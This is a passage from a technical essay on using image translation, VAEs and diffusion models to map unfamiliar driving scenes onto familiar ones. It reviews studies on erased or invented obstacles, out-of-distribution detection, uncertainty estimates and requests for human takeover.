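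If every foggy and clear training image were labelled "obstacle" or "empty road", group matching would prevent the translation from swapping the two. But someone has to supply those labels, and can do so only for things they thought to look for. Shrestha and Fu got some of theirs automatically from CLIP, a model that relates images to text. Their theory also requires each foggy image to have a single clear counterpart, which is harder to satisfy. A grey shape in fog may be a red car or a blue one, so several clear pictures can be correct, and Shrestha and Fu acknowledge that their theory does not cover this case. It also does not apply to a scene that has no familiar counterpart.

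### When one collection has more obstacles than the other

Even a translator that never exchanges contents has to change them if the two collections contain different proportions of obstacles. Let p be the share of unfamiliar training images that show an obstacle and q the share of familiar ones. Exact matching requires that a share q of the translated images show one. If q is smaller than p, the translator must erase at least

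1 − q/p

of the obstacles. Suppose that 10% of the foggy images contain an obstacle but only 1% of the clear ones do. Out of 1,000 foggy images, 100 show an obstacle, but only 10 of the translated images may, so at least 90 of the 100 obstacles must vanish. With the percentages reversed, 100 translated images must show an obstacle when only 10 of the originals did. The translator then has to invent one in at least 90 of the 990 scenes with an empty road.

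This calculation concerns the collections used in training. If both had the same share of obstacles, a finished translator would not erase any merely because the car later drove somewhere with more of them. An actual translator may also erase less than the 90% that a perfect match would require, because real training matches the distributions only approximately and a discriminator may miss small, distant objects.

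The cycle loss pushes the translator to keep enough information for the reverse translator to restore an obstacle, but that information does not have to be visible. Casey Chu and colleagues found in 2017 that CycleGAN can hide details of the original image in a faint pattern that people barely notice. The reverse translator can use the pattern to redraw the obstacle, while a driving policy that has never learned to use it receives a picture of an empty road.

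Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, demonstrated the effect with brain tumours. They used 1,700 artificial MRI images, half of them with tumours, and translated one type of scan (FLAIR) into another (T1). They trained CycleGAN on source images that were half healthy and half tumour, and varied the share of tumours in the target images from 0% to 100% in eleven steps. They also trained a conditional GAN and a network that simply minimises the average pixel error. These two learned from paired images, so the share of tumours changed in both the source and target images. They tested the resulting 33 models on 300 held-out images, 53% of which showed a tumour, and used an image classifier with 80% accuracy in place of a doctor.

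The classifier found tumours in CycleGAN's translations more often when the target collection contained more of them. A CycleGAN trained with only healthy target images removed tumours, and one trained with only tumour images added them to healthy brains. The classifier's results changed less for the conditional GAN, but that network's pixel errors still varied with the share of tumours. The network trained on pixel error was the most consistent, failing clearly only when its training images contained no tumours and the test images did.

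The classifier made too many mistakes to give exact rates of erasure, and Cohen and colleagues call their most extreme cases a caricature. But they changed only the composition of the target collection between CycleGANs, so the trend is good evidence that unequal frequencies cause the effect. They advise against letting doctors interpret such images directly, but don't discourage using them as extra training data. A car that steers by translated images runs the same risk of misinterpretation, with much less time to detect mistakes.

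Paired training reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), a review of artificial images in cancer research, reports that pix2pix was more stable than CycleGAN but probably still invented some features. One possible cause is that the discriminator learned to detect a feature, such as a tumour, that is more common in one image collection.

Evidence from driving is less direct. *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation in Autonomous Driving* (Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2024) lists omitted and invented objects among the known faults of translators. The study used pix2pix and CycleGAN to make simulated images look real, then ran vehicle-detection and lane-keeping software on the results. Across 13 standard measures of image quality, better scores did not consistently go with better behaviour by the driving software. A measure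 adapted to each task correlated more strongly with that behaviour. This supports judging translations by what the car does with them, but the study did not vary how often objects appeared.

### Objects that the familiar images do not contain

A diffusion model rebuilds every scene from things it has learned to generate, so it could remove a lost tyre from the road just as it could remove the crocodile, even though it has no second collection to match.

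*Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis* (Lis, Nakka and colleagues, 2019) uses this weakness to find unexpected objects. A first network labels every pixel of the camera image with a category from a fixed list, such as road, car or building, so a lost tyre gets a wrong label. A second network, a successor of pix2pix, then generates a new street scene from the labels alone. The tyre is missing from the generated image, so comparing that image with the original photograph reveals the tyre.

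Lis and colleagues trained a third network to find the differences that matter between the two images. Subtracting one image from the other would not work, because a redrawn car may have a different colour and a redrawn wall a different texture. To train the network, they took street images with correct labels, gave some objects a random wrong label, redrew the scenes, and had the network locate the altered objects. This imitates what happens to an unknown object without requiring any examples of one.

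Lis and colleagues tested the method on Lost and Found, a set of images of streets with small items such as cargo and toys lying on them, and on 60 of their own images of objects such as animals, rocks and lost tyres. It did better than uncertainty measures from a single network or an ensemble of four, and better than an autoencoder, a relative of the VAE, trained on patches of road. They found that autoencoders often return a slightly worse copy of the whole image, including the unexpected object. Whether a generative model erases an unknown object therefore depends on how much of the original image gets through, and labels pass on only a tyre's outline and a wrong category.

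Newer detectors outperform this one. Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, compared published results on a filtered version of Lost and Found and on an obstacle test with 327 images, some taken at night or in snow. In the table, precision is the share of flagged pixels that belong to an obstacle, averaged over settings from low to high sensitivity. False alarms are the share of ordinary pixels that a detector flags when it is sensitive enough to catch 95% of obstacle pixels.

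| Detector | Obstacle test: precision (%) | Obstacle test: false alarms (%) | Lost and Found: precision (%) | Lost and Found: false alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 1.06 | 77.20 | 2.89 | 82.03 |
| Image resynthesis (Lis and colleagues) | 37.71 | 4.70 | 57.08 | 8.82 |
| PixOOD | 88.90 | 0.30 | 85.07 | 4.46 |
| UEM | 94.38 | 0.10 | 81.04 | 1.45 |
| RbA | 95.12 | 0.08 | 79.25 | 22.57 |

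Training for RbA and UEM included stand-ins for unknown objects, typically cut-outs from other photo collections pasted into street scenes. Shoeb and colleagues warn that this may make the detectors better at finding pasted objects than truly new ones. But PixOOD used no such examples, and RbA still reached 87.85% precision on the obstacle test without them. Part of the progress comes from better visual features. With DINOv2, a large general-purpose vision model, checking how strongly each pixel matched any known category gave 42.73%, more than resynthesis. Later methods that also use generative models did much better than the original resynthesis method, with DaCUP reaching 81.50%. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports a gain of 6.4 points over the strong Mask2Anomaly detector on a related test.

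### Attacks on the translator

A translator is a neural network, so it gives an attacker another target. *Deceiving Image-to-Image Translation Networks for Autonomous Driving with Adversarial Perturbations* (Wang, Cho and Yoon, 2020) showed that small, deliberately chosen changes to an image, some of them hard for a person to see, can disrupt both paired and unpaired translators. A slight rotation or shift of the whole image can also badly degrade the result, so a knock to the camera's mounting could have a similar effect without an attacker.

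Resynthesis can reveal some attacks on other parts of the system, such as the labelling network. When Lis and colleagues redrew scenes from the labels of a network under attack, the labels were so wrong that the results looked nothing like the photographs, and a simple comparison exposed the attack. If an attacker changed only one small part of a translated image, the difference would be much harder to find.

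### Remedies

One remedy is to penalise a translator when the labels of a scene change. CyCADA, a method that Judy Hoffman and colleagues published in 2018, uses a labelling network trained on the original kind of image and requires it to give the same labels before and after translation. Bujwid, Azizpour and colleagues (2018), in *GANtruth*, objected that such a network cannot be expected to label translated images well, because they look different from those it learned on. Their own loss compares the labels of the translated image with the true labels of the original:

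L_GT = Σ ℓ(f(G(x\*)), y\*)

Here y\* stands for the true labels of x\*, f is a labelling network trained on the target kind of image, and ℓ measures the disagreement between the two. Bujwid and colleagues translated simulated street scenes, for which the simulator supplies y\*, into realistic ones. The standard translator, UNIT, produced black skies and vegetation growing on buildings. Adding losses for category labels and depth to UNIT removed the largest of these errors, and people found the new images more realistic than UNIT's in 70% of comparisons.

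The practical benefit was smaller. A labelling network trained on GANtruth's images scored 26.6% for overlap with the correct labels on real street images. Training on the untranslated simulator images gave 24.9%, UNIT's translations gave 23.0%, and real images gave 57.0%. Adding CyCADA's loss to GANtruth made the results worse.

For a translator that runs in a car, f is easy to obtain because labelling networks for familiar images already exist, but the true labels y\* have to come from a simulator or people who label images taken in fog. Moreover, the loss helps preserve only what the labels record. If the list of categories doesn't include mattresses and f would label a mattress as road, the translator can replace it with road without increasing the loss. Small objects also have little effect on an average over all pixels. An obstacle of 30 by 30 pixels takes up less than 0.2% of an image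 of 1,024 by 512. *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* suggests adding a separate loss for marked regions such as tumours, and the same could be done for obstacles if somebody has marked them.

Sobolewski and colleagues and the PreFixer study instead used control losses, which penalise a translator when the policy's command changes. If the policy brakes for obstacles, such a loss directly targets the obstacle exchange, because deleting an obstacle would change the command. It does not protect objects that do not yet affect the command. A pedestrian on the pavement may not alter the steering or speed until stepping into the road, so the translator could learn to omit pedestrians on pavements. A policy that plans ahead or slows down near pedestrians would need that information earlier. Neither study tested its control loss with obstacles.

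The car can also keep the original image and use it to check the translation. The policy would drive from the translated image while a separate detector looked for obstacles in the original, and the car would slow down if the detector found something where the translation showed open road. The obstacle test's night and snow scenes are some evidence that good detectors can work on unfamiliar-looking images, but results vary considerably between tests. To catch 95% of obstacle pixels, RbA had to flag only 0.08% of ordinary pixels on the obstacle test but 22.57% on Lost and Found, a rate that would make a car brake constantly. None of the translator experiments described so far tried this.

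This check works better for erased objects than for invented ones. If the detector finds an obstacle that is missing from the translation, the car can slow down, which usually does little harm. If the translation contains an obstacle that the detector does not find, either the translator invented it or the detector missed a real one. Cancelling the braking would be safe only if the obstacle was invented, and the car has no way to distinguish the two cases.

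## Using many candidate analogues instead of one

A translator that produces a single familiar image gives the driving software no sign of when that image is wrong. McAllister and colleagues proposed generating many familiar images that could correspond to the real scene and comparing the predictions they lead to. The car can carry on if the predictions agree, even if the images look very different, but should be cautious if the predictions conflict.

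Their system takes a camera image and a planned sequence of steering commands, predicts whether the robot car will hit something, and signals a person to take over when the risk is too high. It does not choose the steering commands itself.

### From one camera image to a hundred predictions

The familiar images come from a VAE. Each camera image has 64 by 36 pixels with three colour values each, or 6,912 numbers, and the VAE compresses these into 32 latent variables, written z. Its encoder, q(z | x), gives a bell curve for each latent variable, with a mean and a standard deviation, instead of a single value. Its decoder, p(x | z), turns any set of 32 values back into an image. Training uses only familiar images and maximises

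L = E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards the VAE for recovering the original image from values of z sampled from the encoder's curves. In the second term, KL measures how far those curves are from p(z), a fixed starting assumption that every latent variable has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Without this penalty, the encoder could shrink each curve almost to a point, and every sample from it would give nearly the same picture.

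When the car encounters an unfamiliar image x\*, the system encodes it, samples a set of latent values and decodes them into a picture. The decoder has only learned to generate familiar scenes, so the picture usually looks like one. A collision predictor then takes the picture and the planned steering as input. The system repeats this for a total of 100 samples and collects the predictions.

In symbols, the distribution over analogues is

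p(x | x\*) = ∫ p(x | z) p(z | x\*) dz

The integral runs over every possible latent description z and weights the familiar images that fit each description by how well that description fits the real scene. This assumes that z contains everything the two images have in common. If z records where the road and the obstacles are, the other details of a country road add no information about what the matching city street should look like.

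The full prediction adds the collision predictor. Let A be the planned steering commands, y the outcome (collision or not), w the predictor's weights and D the training data:

p(y | x\*, A) = ∭ p(y | x, A, w) p(w | D) p(x | z) p(z | x\*) dw dx dz

Each factor describes one source of uncertainty:

- p(z | x\*) covers which underlying scene the unfamiliar image shows.
- p(x | z) covers how that scene would look in familiar surroundings.
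- p(w | D) covers which predictor weights are right, given limited training data.
- p(y | x, A, w) covers whether a predictor with those weights expects a crash.

Nobody can calculate this integral exactly for real images, so the 100 samples approximate it. The formula also treats the steering commands as familiar, on the grounds that the same kind of controller chooses them in training and in use.

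For the collision predictor, McAllister and colleagues tried three approximate Bayesian methods. A bootstrap ensemble trains several networks, each on a different random selection of the data. Concrete dropout randomly switches off parts of one network each time it makes a prediction. Bayes by Backprop learns a bell curve for each weight and samples the weight from it. They also tried an ordinary network with fixed weights.

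### When the car asks for help

From the collected predictions, the system calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the time until a collision. It asks for help if

μ − β · σ < 2 seconds

where β sets how cautious the car is. Suppose the mean is 5 seconds and β is 2. With a standard deviation of 1 second, the left-hand side is 3 seconds and the car continues. With a standard deviation of 2 seconds, it is 1 second and the car asks for help, although the average prediction has not changed. The switch comes at 1.5 seconds.

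The spread has two parts. If t is the predicted time to collision, a standard identity gives

Var(t) = E_x[Var_w(t | x)] + Var_x(E_w[t | x])

The first part of the uncertainty is how much the predictors disagree about the same picture, averaged over the pictures. The second is how much their average prediction changes from one picture to another. An ordinary network with fixed weights has none of the first part, but it can still have the second if there is a VAE in front of it. An odd ceiling colour need not make the car more uncertain, because neither part grows if the sampled pictures differ only in their ceilings and the predictor ignores ceilings.

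### Three tests

McAllister and colleagues tested the system on recorded drives in which a random controller steered. They counted a crash as averted if the system would have asked for help beforehand, assuming that help always works. Lowering β lets the car drive on its own more of the time but averts fewer crashes, so they compared methods at equal levels of autonomy.

The first test changed only the textures of the walls and floors. A simulated car learned in three environments and was then evaluated in a fourth with the same layout. The evaluation used 30,000 motions, each consisting of one image followed by 16 steering commands. The VAE improved the trade-off for all four predictors. Some of the sampled images showed different colours or even different types of object, but at least some preserved what mattered for avoiding a collision.

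In the second test, the car had to avoid orange and white traffic cones, which were unfamiliar to it. The VAE again helped, at least when the car drove itself most of the time. In one drive that McAllister and colleagues show, the system's uncertainty was low in the familiar environment and high when a cone was visible. This test is the most relevant of the three to unknown obstacles, but a cone standing on a floor is not very different from the other objects the car had learned to avoid.

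The third test used a real remote-control car. The training data were 53,018 motions from one building, and the test data were 29,138 motions from another with different hallway widths, floors, walls and ceilings. In the sampled pictures, the floor often had a different colour or shine, but doors and objects remained. The table gives the percentage of crashes averted when the car drove itself 50%, 70% or 90% of the time.

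| Method | New building, 50% | New building, 70% | New building, 90% | Training building, 50% | Training building, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 85.3 | 73.9 | 50.7 | 100.0 | 88.7 |
| Ordinary network + VAE | 87.5 | 76.1 | 50.8 | 99.9 | 86.0 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 89.6 | 81.7 | 65.2 | 100.0 | 92.5 |
| Bootstrap ensemble + VAE | 91.4 | 83.0 | 64.0 | 99.8 | 93.0 |
| Concrete dropout | 82.0 | 74.9 | 56.8 | 95.3 | 91.1 |
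| Concrete dropout + VAE | 88.9 | 79.1 | 56.6 | 100.0 | 90.9 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 83.2 | 76.5 | 56.3 | 95.4 | 90.4 |
| Bayes by Backprop + VAE | 89.1 | 79.5 | 56.1 | 99.9 | 91.4 |
| Image likelihood alone | 23.6 | 13.3 | 7.6 | 18.3 | 2.9 |
| Ordinary network + image likelihood | 81.3 | 62.0 | 7.6 | 100.0 | 88.7 |

The VAE helped every predictor when the car relied on human help half the time, but at 90% autonomy it made almost no difference, and the ensemble did slightly worse with it. This result is discouraging because a car that needs a person half the time is of little use. It also differs from the cone test, where the advantage appeared at high autonomy. The table doesn't show how much results varied across repeated runs, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

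Translation also recovered only a small part of the performance the car lost by changing buildings. At 50% autonomy, the plain ensemble averted every crash in the training building and 89.6% in the new one. The VAE recovered 1.8 of the 10.4 points lost. It raised the scores of concrete dropout and Bayes by Backprop more in the new building, by 6.9 and 5.9 points, but it also raised them by 4.7 and 4.5 points in the training building. Much of their improvement may therefore be unrelated to unfamiliar images. Averaging over many slightly different images might simply make an erratic predictor steadier.

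Using several predictors helped more than using several pictures. Replacing the ordinary network with an ensemble added 4.3 points at 50% autonomy and 14.5 at 90%, while adding the VAE to the ordinary network gained 2.2 and 0.1. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) also reports that ensembles of only a few models, without any translation, detected most failures in simulated driving with no false alarms. These results show that ensembles are often useful on the images researchers have tried, which is consistent with the argument that they can be confidently wrong on unfamiliar ones.

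### Why image likelihood is a poor warning

A simpler system would skip the collision predictor and ask for help whenever a VAE estimates that an image is improbable under the training distribution. McAllister and colleagues tested this rule, and it was by far the worst method in the table, averting 23.6% of crashes at 50% autonomy and 7.6% at 90%.

Those figures are worse than chance. A car that asked for help at random half the time would avert about half its crashes, or more if it could ask several times before each one. Unfamiliarity alone cannot explain the result, because the rule did just as badly in the training building. One possible reason is that a camera close to a wall captures little except a plain surface, and generative models tend to assign high probability to plain images. The rule would then be least likely to trigger a request for help just before a crash.

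Combining likelihood with the ordinary network did not help either. The combined rule matched the ordinary network in the training building but averted far fewer crashes in the new one. At 90% autonomy in the new building, it averted 7.6% of crashes, compared with 50.7% for the network alone.

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would stop the car too often, because an unfamiliar image may be harmless, as the black ceiling shows. Likelihood is also not a good way of detecting them. McAllister and colleagues found that the likelihoods of images from the two buildings overlapped considerably.

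The overlap also occurs in models other than their small VAE. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained three types of generative model, including VAEs, on small photographs of things such as dogs, trucks and horses. All three types gave a higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers, which were not in the training data, than to photographs of the kind they were trained on.

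*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) attributes much of this to image complexity. Simple images received the highest likelihoods and complex ones the lowest, regardless of what the model had trained on. Correcting the likelihood for an image's complexity produced a detector that performed about as well as the best of its time.

In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), Nalisnick and colleagues offered another explanation, which a biased coin can illustrate. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. Yet almost every sequence people see will have roughly 60 heads, because there are so many of those. An all-heads sequence would be suspicious even though it is the most probable one. Likewise, a plain image can have a higher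 likelihood than any training image and still be unlike all of them. Their test therefore flags images with unusually high or unusually low likelihood, and it detected several of the difficult cases from 2018.

Researchers have since proposed many other corrections. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still treats the problem as open and objects that the earlier corrections reduce everything the model has learned to one or a few numbers. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the problem comes from using raw pixels. Using a diffusion model to estimate the likelihood of features from a pretrained vision model gave results on a par with leading detectors. So likelihood can detect unfamiliar inputs in the right setting, but it still doesn't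 tell a car whether an input is dangerous.

The other common warning signal is reconstruction error, the difference between an image and the VAE's copy of it. McAllister and colleagues rejected it because, like the first, it doesn't reflect what matters for the task. VAE copies are also blurry, so the error is large even for familiar images, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-based Penalty* (2022) points out.

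*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Calzana, 2019) provides the best evidence for reconstruction error. Its monitor, SelfOracle, learns to reconstruct camera images from normal driving and fits a curve to its errors on them. It uses the curve to set a threshold that normal driving should rarely exceed, for example once in 1,000 images. In 72 simulations with rain, snow and changing daylight that the driving network had not trained on, SelfOracle predicted 77% of crashes and departures from the road, up to six seconds ahead. Its false alarm rate in normal conditions was 1%.

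These results are consistent with McAllister and colleagues' given what caused the failures. In the SelfOracle simulations, unfamiliarity was a good guide to danger because the strange weather itself made the driving network fail. In one example, the error rose moderately in light rain, when the car drifted from the centre of the road, and crossed the threshold in heavy rain at night, when the car left the road. The 1% figure also applies only to familiar conditions, so it does not measure how often SelfOracle would stop a car for a harmless change, such as a new ceiling colour.

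### Whether an unfamiliar image produces a wide spread

McAllister and colleagues intended a completely unfamiliar image to produce a broad range of analogues, which would lead to conflicting predictions and make the car drive cautiously. Nothing in the VAE's training ensures this. The encoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation for any image, but it learned to set them only on familiar images. McAllister and colleagues acknowledge that the encoder may behave unpredictably on unfamiliar ones and that the method comes with no guarantee.

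McAllister and colleagues took ten samples of the latent variables for each image and plotted them in two dimensions to see where unfamiliar images landed. Images from the new building often landed in regions that few training images occupied, but rarely in regions that none did. The researchers find this reassuring because the decoder has learned to produce sensible pictures from those regions. However, an image with no meaningful counterpart can also land among familiar images. The decoder will then turn it into several similar, plausible but irrelevant scenes, and the car would keep driving because its predictions would agree.

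In *Remedying uncertainty representations in visual inference through Explaining-Away Variational Autoencoders*, Catoni, Martos and colleagues (2024) found this behaviour in standard VAEs. They trained a VAE on handwritten digits and then showed it chest X-rays, pictures of clothing and images with shuffled pixels. Its reconstructions still looked surprisingly like digits, and the average standard deviation of its latent variables did not increase. In another experiment, they gradually blurred chest X-rays or added noise to them. The uncertainty of a VAE trained on clear X-rays barely changed, even when the original was no longer recognisable.

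A simplified model shows how this can happen even without any error by the encoder. Suppose the decoder is linear, so that x = Mz + noise, where M is a fixed matrix and the noise in each pixel has variance v. The exact spread of z for a given image is then

Cov(z | x) = (I + MᵀM / v)⁻¹

where I is the covariance under the starting assumption p(z). The image x does not appear on the right-hand side. Every image, familiar or not, gives exactly the same spread, and only the mean changes. Real decoders are not linear, so their spread can vary from image to image, but nothing ties it to how unfamiliar the image is.

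This limits the repair McAllister and colleagues suggest, which is to replace the encoder with a slower, more accurate sampling method. They have good reason to suspect the encoder, since *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) reports that encoders overfit their training images more than decoders do, even when tested on new images of the same kind. But in the linear model, perfectly accurate sampling would still give every image the same spread. Accurate sampling also needs a formula for how probable the unfamiliar image is given each z, and McAllister and colleagues explicitly assume that the familiar decoder does not provide one.

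Catoni and colleagues changed the VAE itself. Their version, EA-VAE, adds one latent variable s that multiplies the decoder's whole output. In the linear model, the spread for a given s becomes

Cov(z | x, s) = (I + s² MᵀM / v)⁻¹

When s is close to zero, this is nearly I, which means the image has provided almost no information. Catoni and colleagues show that s becomes small when the best reconstruction points in a very different direction from the image, which should happen when the image is unlike anything in training. In their experiments, both EA-VAE and a digit classifier that used its latent variables became less certain about unfamiliar and corrupted images. Training EA-VAE on small photographic patches took under 10% longer than training an ordinary VAE. Dropout and drawing more samples during training, two common remedies that leave the decoder's assumptions unchanged, did not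 solve the problem.

Ambiguous images, which are more like the foreign stop sign, caused similar trouble. Catoni and colleagues blended pairs of different digits and measured the model's uncertainty as one digit turned into the other. Uncertainty should be highest near the middle, where the image could be either digit. The standard VAE's uncertainty peaked there for only 14 of the 45 pairs, while EA-VAE's did for 44. A VAE has difficulty partly because its encoder gives a single bell curve for each latent variable. If a sign could mean either stop or go, the curves would have to be wide enough to cover both readings and whatever lies between them.

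EA-VAE looks like a natural replacement for the VAE in the 2018 system, but Catoni and colleagues did not test it on driving. Their results on the most complex photographs were only tentative. When they trained on one category of photographs of people, EA-VAE's uncertainty separated other people from objects such as desks and bookcases better than the standard VAE's did.

Even a very wide spread may not make the car request help. Suppose the image is so strange that the analogues are effectively random scenes from training. The intervention rule then treats the situation like average driving on familiar roads, which may be quite safe. For example, if nine in ten of those scenes give a predicted time to collision of 6 seconds and the tenth gives 1 second, the mean is 5.5 seconds and the standard deviation is 1.5. Subtracting two standard deviations from the mean (β = 2) gives 2.5 seconds,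 and the car continues, while subtracting three (β = 3) gives 1 second, and the car requests help.

### Obstacles that the latent variables leave out

The method also assumes that the same latent variables can describe familiar and unfamiliar scenes. McAllister and colleagues expect the encoder to filter out anything that varied little in training and the decoder to replace it with familiar content. That is ideal for an unfamiliar ceiling colour but may be disastrous for a new obstacle, which could be filtered out too because it never appeared in training. To be preserved, the obstacle must resemble a known object closely enough to affect the 32 latent variables. The traffic cones seem to have done so, but a flat plank or a thin cable might not.

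Thin obstacles are especially easy to lose because they cover few pixels. *Semantically-enhanced Deep Collision Prediction for Autonomous Navigation using Aerial Robots* (2023) describes a VAE, designed for drones, that gives extra weight to these obstacles. The VAE compresses depth images, in which each pixel records a distance, from 270 by 480 pixels to 128 latent variables and can still reconstruct thin objects.

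*CMRL* (2026), also about drones, gives the VAE's encoder an ordinary depth image but trains the decoder to produce a version that marks where the drone could collide. The latent variables then have to keep the shapes that matter for collisions and can discard the rest. Both methods train the VAE to preserve information about danger more than appearance, which fits the aim of the 2018 method better than plain reconstruction does. But the weights and collision markings come from the training scenes, so neither method ensures that the latent variables will keep a new type of obstacle.

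A collision predictor can also learn how uncertain to be without generating images. *MonoMPC* (2025) describes a robot with one camera that predicts a range of possible distances to the nearest obstacle for each planned action. A model trained only to match the recorded distances may give ranges that are too wide, which makes safe actions look risky, or too narrow. MonoMPC therefore trains the model so that distances sampled from the range imply no risk if the action was in fact safe and high risk if it was not. This builds into training McAllister and colleagues' principle that uncertainty matters only where it affects collisions. On an unfamiliar image, however, the range is again the output of a network working outside its training distribution.

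### Choosing the most certain picture

The later method most similar to the 2018 one also generates several analogues but uses them differently. In *Visual-based Autonomous Driving Deployment from a Stochastic and Uncertainty-aware Perspective*, Tai, Yun and colleagues (2019) trained a driving policy in the CARLA simulator in three weather conditions and tested it in a fourth, hard rain. Their translator is a GAN that separates the content of an image from its style. It combines the content of the rainy image with three familiar styles, such as a clear sunset, to make three pictures of the same scene. Unlike McAllister and colleagues' VAE, the GAN needed images of the unfamiliar weather for training.

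For each picture, the policy outputs an action a and its own estimate σ of how uncertain that action is. It learns both by minimising

½ ‖a\* − a‖² / σ² + ½ log σ²

where a\* is what the expert driver did. A large σ reduces the penalty for a wrong action but has a cost of its own. If the same training image appears with several conflicting actions, the best σ² is their average squared distance from the prediction.

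The car then takes the action with the lowest σ. When the pictures disagree, McAllister and colleagues treat this as a reason for caution, while Tai and colleagues pick the best picture. In one of Tai and colleagues' examples, the sunset picture produced so little steering that the car might have hit the vehicle ahead, and the system chose a safer command from another picture.

On 25 routes with other cars and pedestrians, each driven three times, the method completed 60.0% of drives on average. The same translator with only one translated picture per frame completed 50.1%, compared with 44.0% for CycleGAN and 14.7% for no translation. Using three pictures instead of one therefore added about seven completed drives out of 75. The average distance between collisions with fixed objects rose more clearly, from 2.46 km to 9.56 km, while the distance between collisions with cars rose only from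 1.78 km to 2.04 km.

This choice of action is worrying because the uncertainty estimate reflects how much the expert's actions varied for similar training images, so a policy can be very certain about a picture that misrepresents the scene. If one picture showed a clear road in place of a foreign stop sign and another showed something puzzling, the car would act on the clear road. The system also selects acceleration, steering and braking separately, so it could take the steering from one picture and the braking from another, a combination that may suit neither. These problems didn't matter much in Tai and colleagues' test because all three pictures had the same content and differed mainly in weather. The method makes a policy more robust to changes in appearance but doesn't address uncertainty about what is on the road.

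*Ensembling with Deep Generative Views* (2021) applies a similar idea to classifying photographs. The method finds an image's latent description in a GAN, makes many small random changes to it, and averages the classifier's answers over the resulting pictures. The engineers set the amount of variation by hand, which guarantees that the pictures differ. However, the variation does not increase when an image is unfamiliar, and too much of it can change the property the classifier is meant to recognise. Results improved when the average also included the original photograph, but a car that did the same would be giving its predictor the unfamiliar image that translation was supposed to replace.

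### Diffusion models and candidate plans

Diffusion models can produce sharper pictures than a small VAE, and starting from different random noise gives different analogues of the same scene. Delay is again a drawback, because at the earlier example's 350 milliseconds per picture, generating a hundred analogues one after another would take 35 seconds. Generating many at once would shorten the wait but require much more hardware.

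*Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Diffusion Inpainting* (2023) resembles the first half of the 2018 method. It covers part of an image and has a diffusion model trained on familiar images fill in the gap. The result nearly matches the original if the image is familiar and usually differs if it is not, so the method uses the size of the difference to detect unfamiliar images. It never passes the filled-in images to a model that performs a task, so it does not distinguish an odd ceiling from an obstacle.

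*MapDiffusion* (2025) uses diffusion to generate several possible maps of the surrounding lanes and road edges from the car's camera images. The maps differ most in areas the cameras cannot see, such as behind another vehicle. Like McAllister and colleagues' latent variables, these maps describe where the road goes and leave out its colour and texture, but people can also read the maps.

*Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) samples plans instead of scenes. Its driving model, EnDfuser, generates many candidate paths for the car in CARLA, and the spread between them indicates the model's uncertainty about what to do. A simple rule based on that spread raised the model's driving score by 1.7% on one benchmark. The spread directly measures disagreement about the action, which is what ultimately matters. But the model plans from the unfamiliar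 image itself, so the original objection to relying on a network outside its training distribution still applies.

Experiments with robot arms suggest this objection is serious. *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (2025) tested a diffusion policy that had learned to handle a cup in certain positions. When the researchers placed the cup between those positions or gradually moved it out of the camera's view, the robot still produced movements that closely resembled ones from training. The policy seemed to recall memorised movements instead of working out new ones. If a driving model did the same, its candidate paths could all agree because they came from the same memory.

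The robot in *Diff-DAgger* (2024) adds noise to its planned action and measures how well the diffusion policy can remove it, given what the camera sees. It uses this error, rather than the spread between candidates, to judge whether the plan fits the scene. If the error is higher than for nearly all training examples, the plan probably does not fit. The robot asks an expert for help only after several such errors in a row, which reduces false alarms from brief fluctuations. For a car, the wait would have to be very short, since at 50 km/h it travels almost 14 metres every second.

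## Finding analogues by what things do

A car can also search its training recordings for a real scene that calls for the same action and reuse the behaviour it learned there, rather than generate an analogue. Engineers call this retrieval. The policy has already trained on the recorded scene, which can't contain an object that a translator made up. But the search may still return the wrong scene. For example, a search based on appearance might match a crocodile on the road with a fallen branch that an earlier driver rolled over. Searching by what things do should instead find a pedestrian or some other animal that might move.

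### Asking a person what corresponds to what

*Adapting by Analogy*, by Pranay Gupta, Henny Admoni and Andrea Bajcsy, describes a robot arm that looks for analogues by function. The arm has learned to put pens and markers in a mug and now faces a pencil. Nobody has shown it how to handle pencils, but the movements it learned for pens would work.

The robot first checks whether the scene is unfamiliar. Its policy turns each camera image into a list of numbers, and the robot compares the current list with those of the training images by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction. If the similarity is above a threshold, the policy acts on the real image. Otherwise, the robot asks an expert what in the scene corresponds to what in familiar scenes.

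The expert replies with a statement such as "Match pencils with pens". The expert can also state that the tops or left edges of two objects should line up. In the experiments, the expert chose from a small set of templates.

The robot then picks one moment from each training demonstration, when its arm was close to its present position. This shortens the search and makes it more likely that the recorded movement can continue from where the arm is now. A segmentation model, which outlines and labels objects, marks the pencil in the current image x\* and the pen in each recorded image x. The robot ranks the recorded images by how much the corresponding regions overlap:

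f(x, x\*) = Σ_j |r_j ∩ r\*_j| / |r_j ∪ r\*_j|

Here r_j and r\*_j are the j-th pair of corresponding regions. The numerator is the number of pixels in both regions, and the denominator is the number in at least one. If the pencil and the pen each cover 100 pixels and share 60, the pair scores 60/140, or 0.43. A high score means something with the same function lies in roughly the same place.

The expert's statement may be too vague to determine what to do. To detect this, the robot has its policy produce an action plan for every moment it picked and sorts the plans into clusters of similar movements. It then calculates the entropy of the plans that belong to the best-matching scenes:

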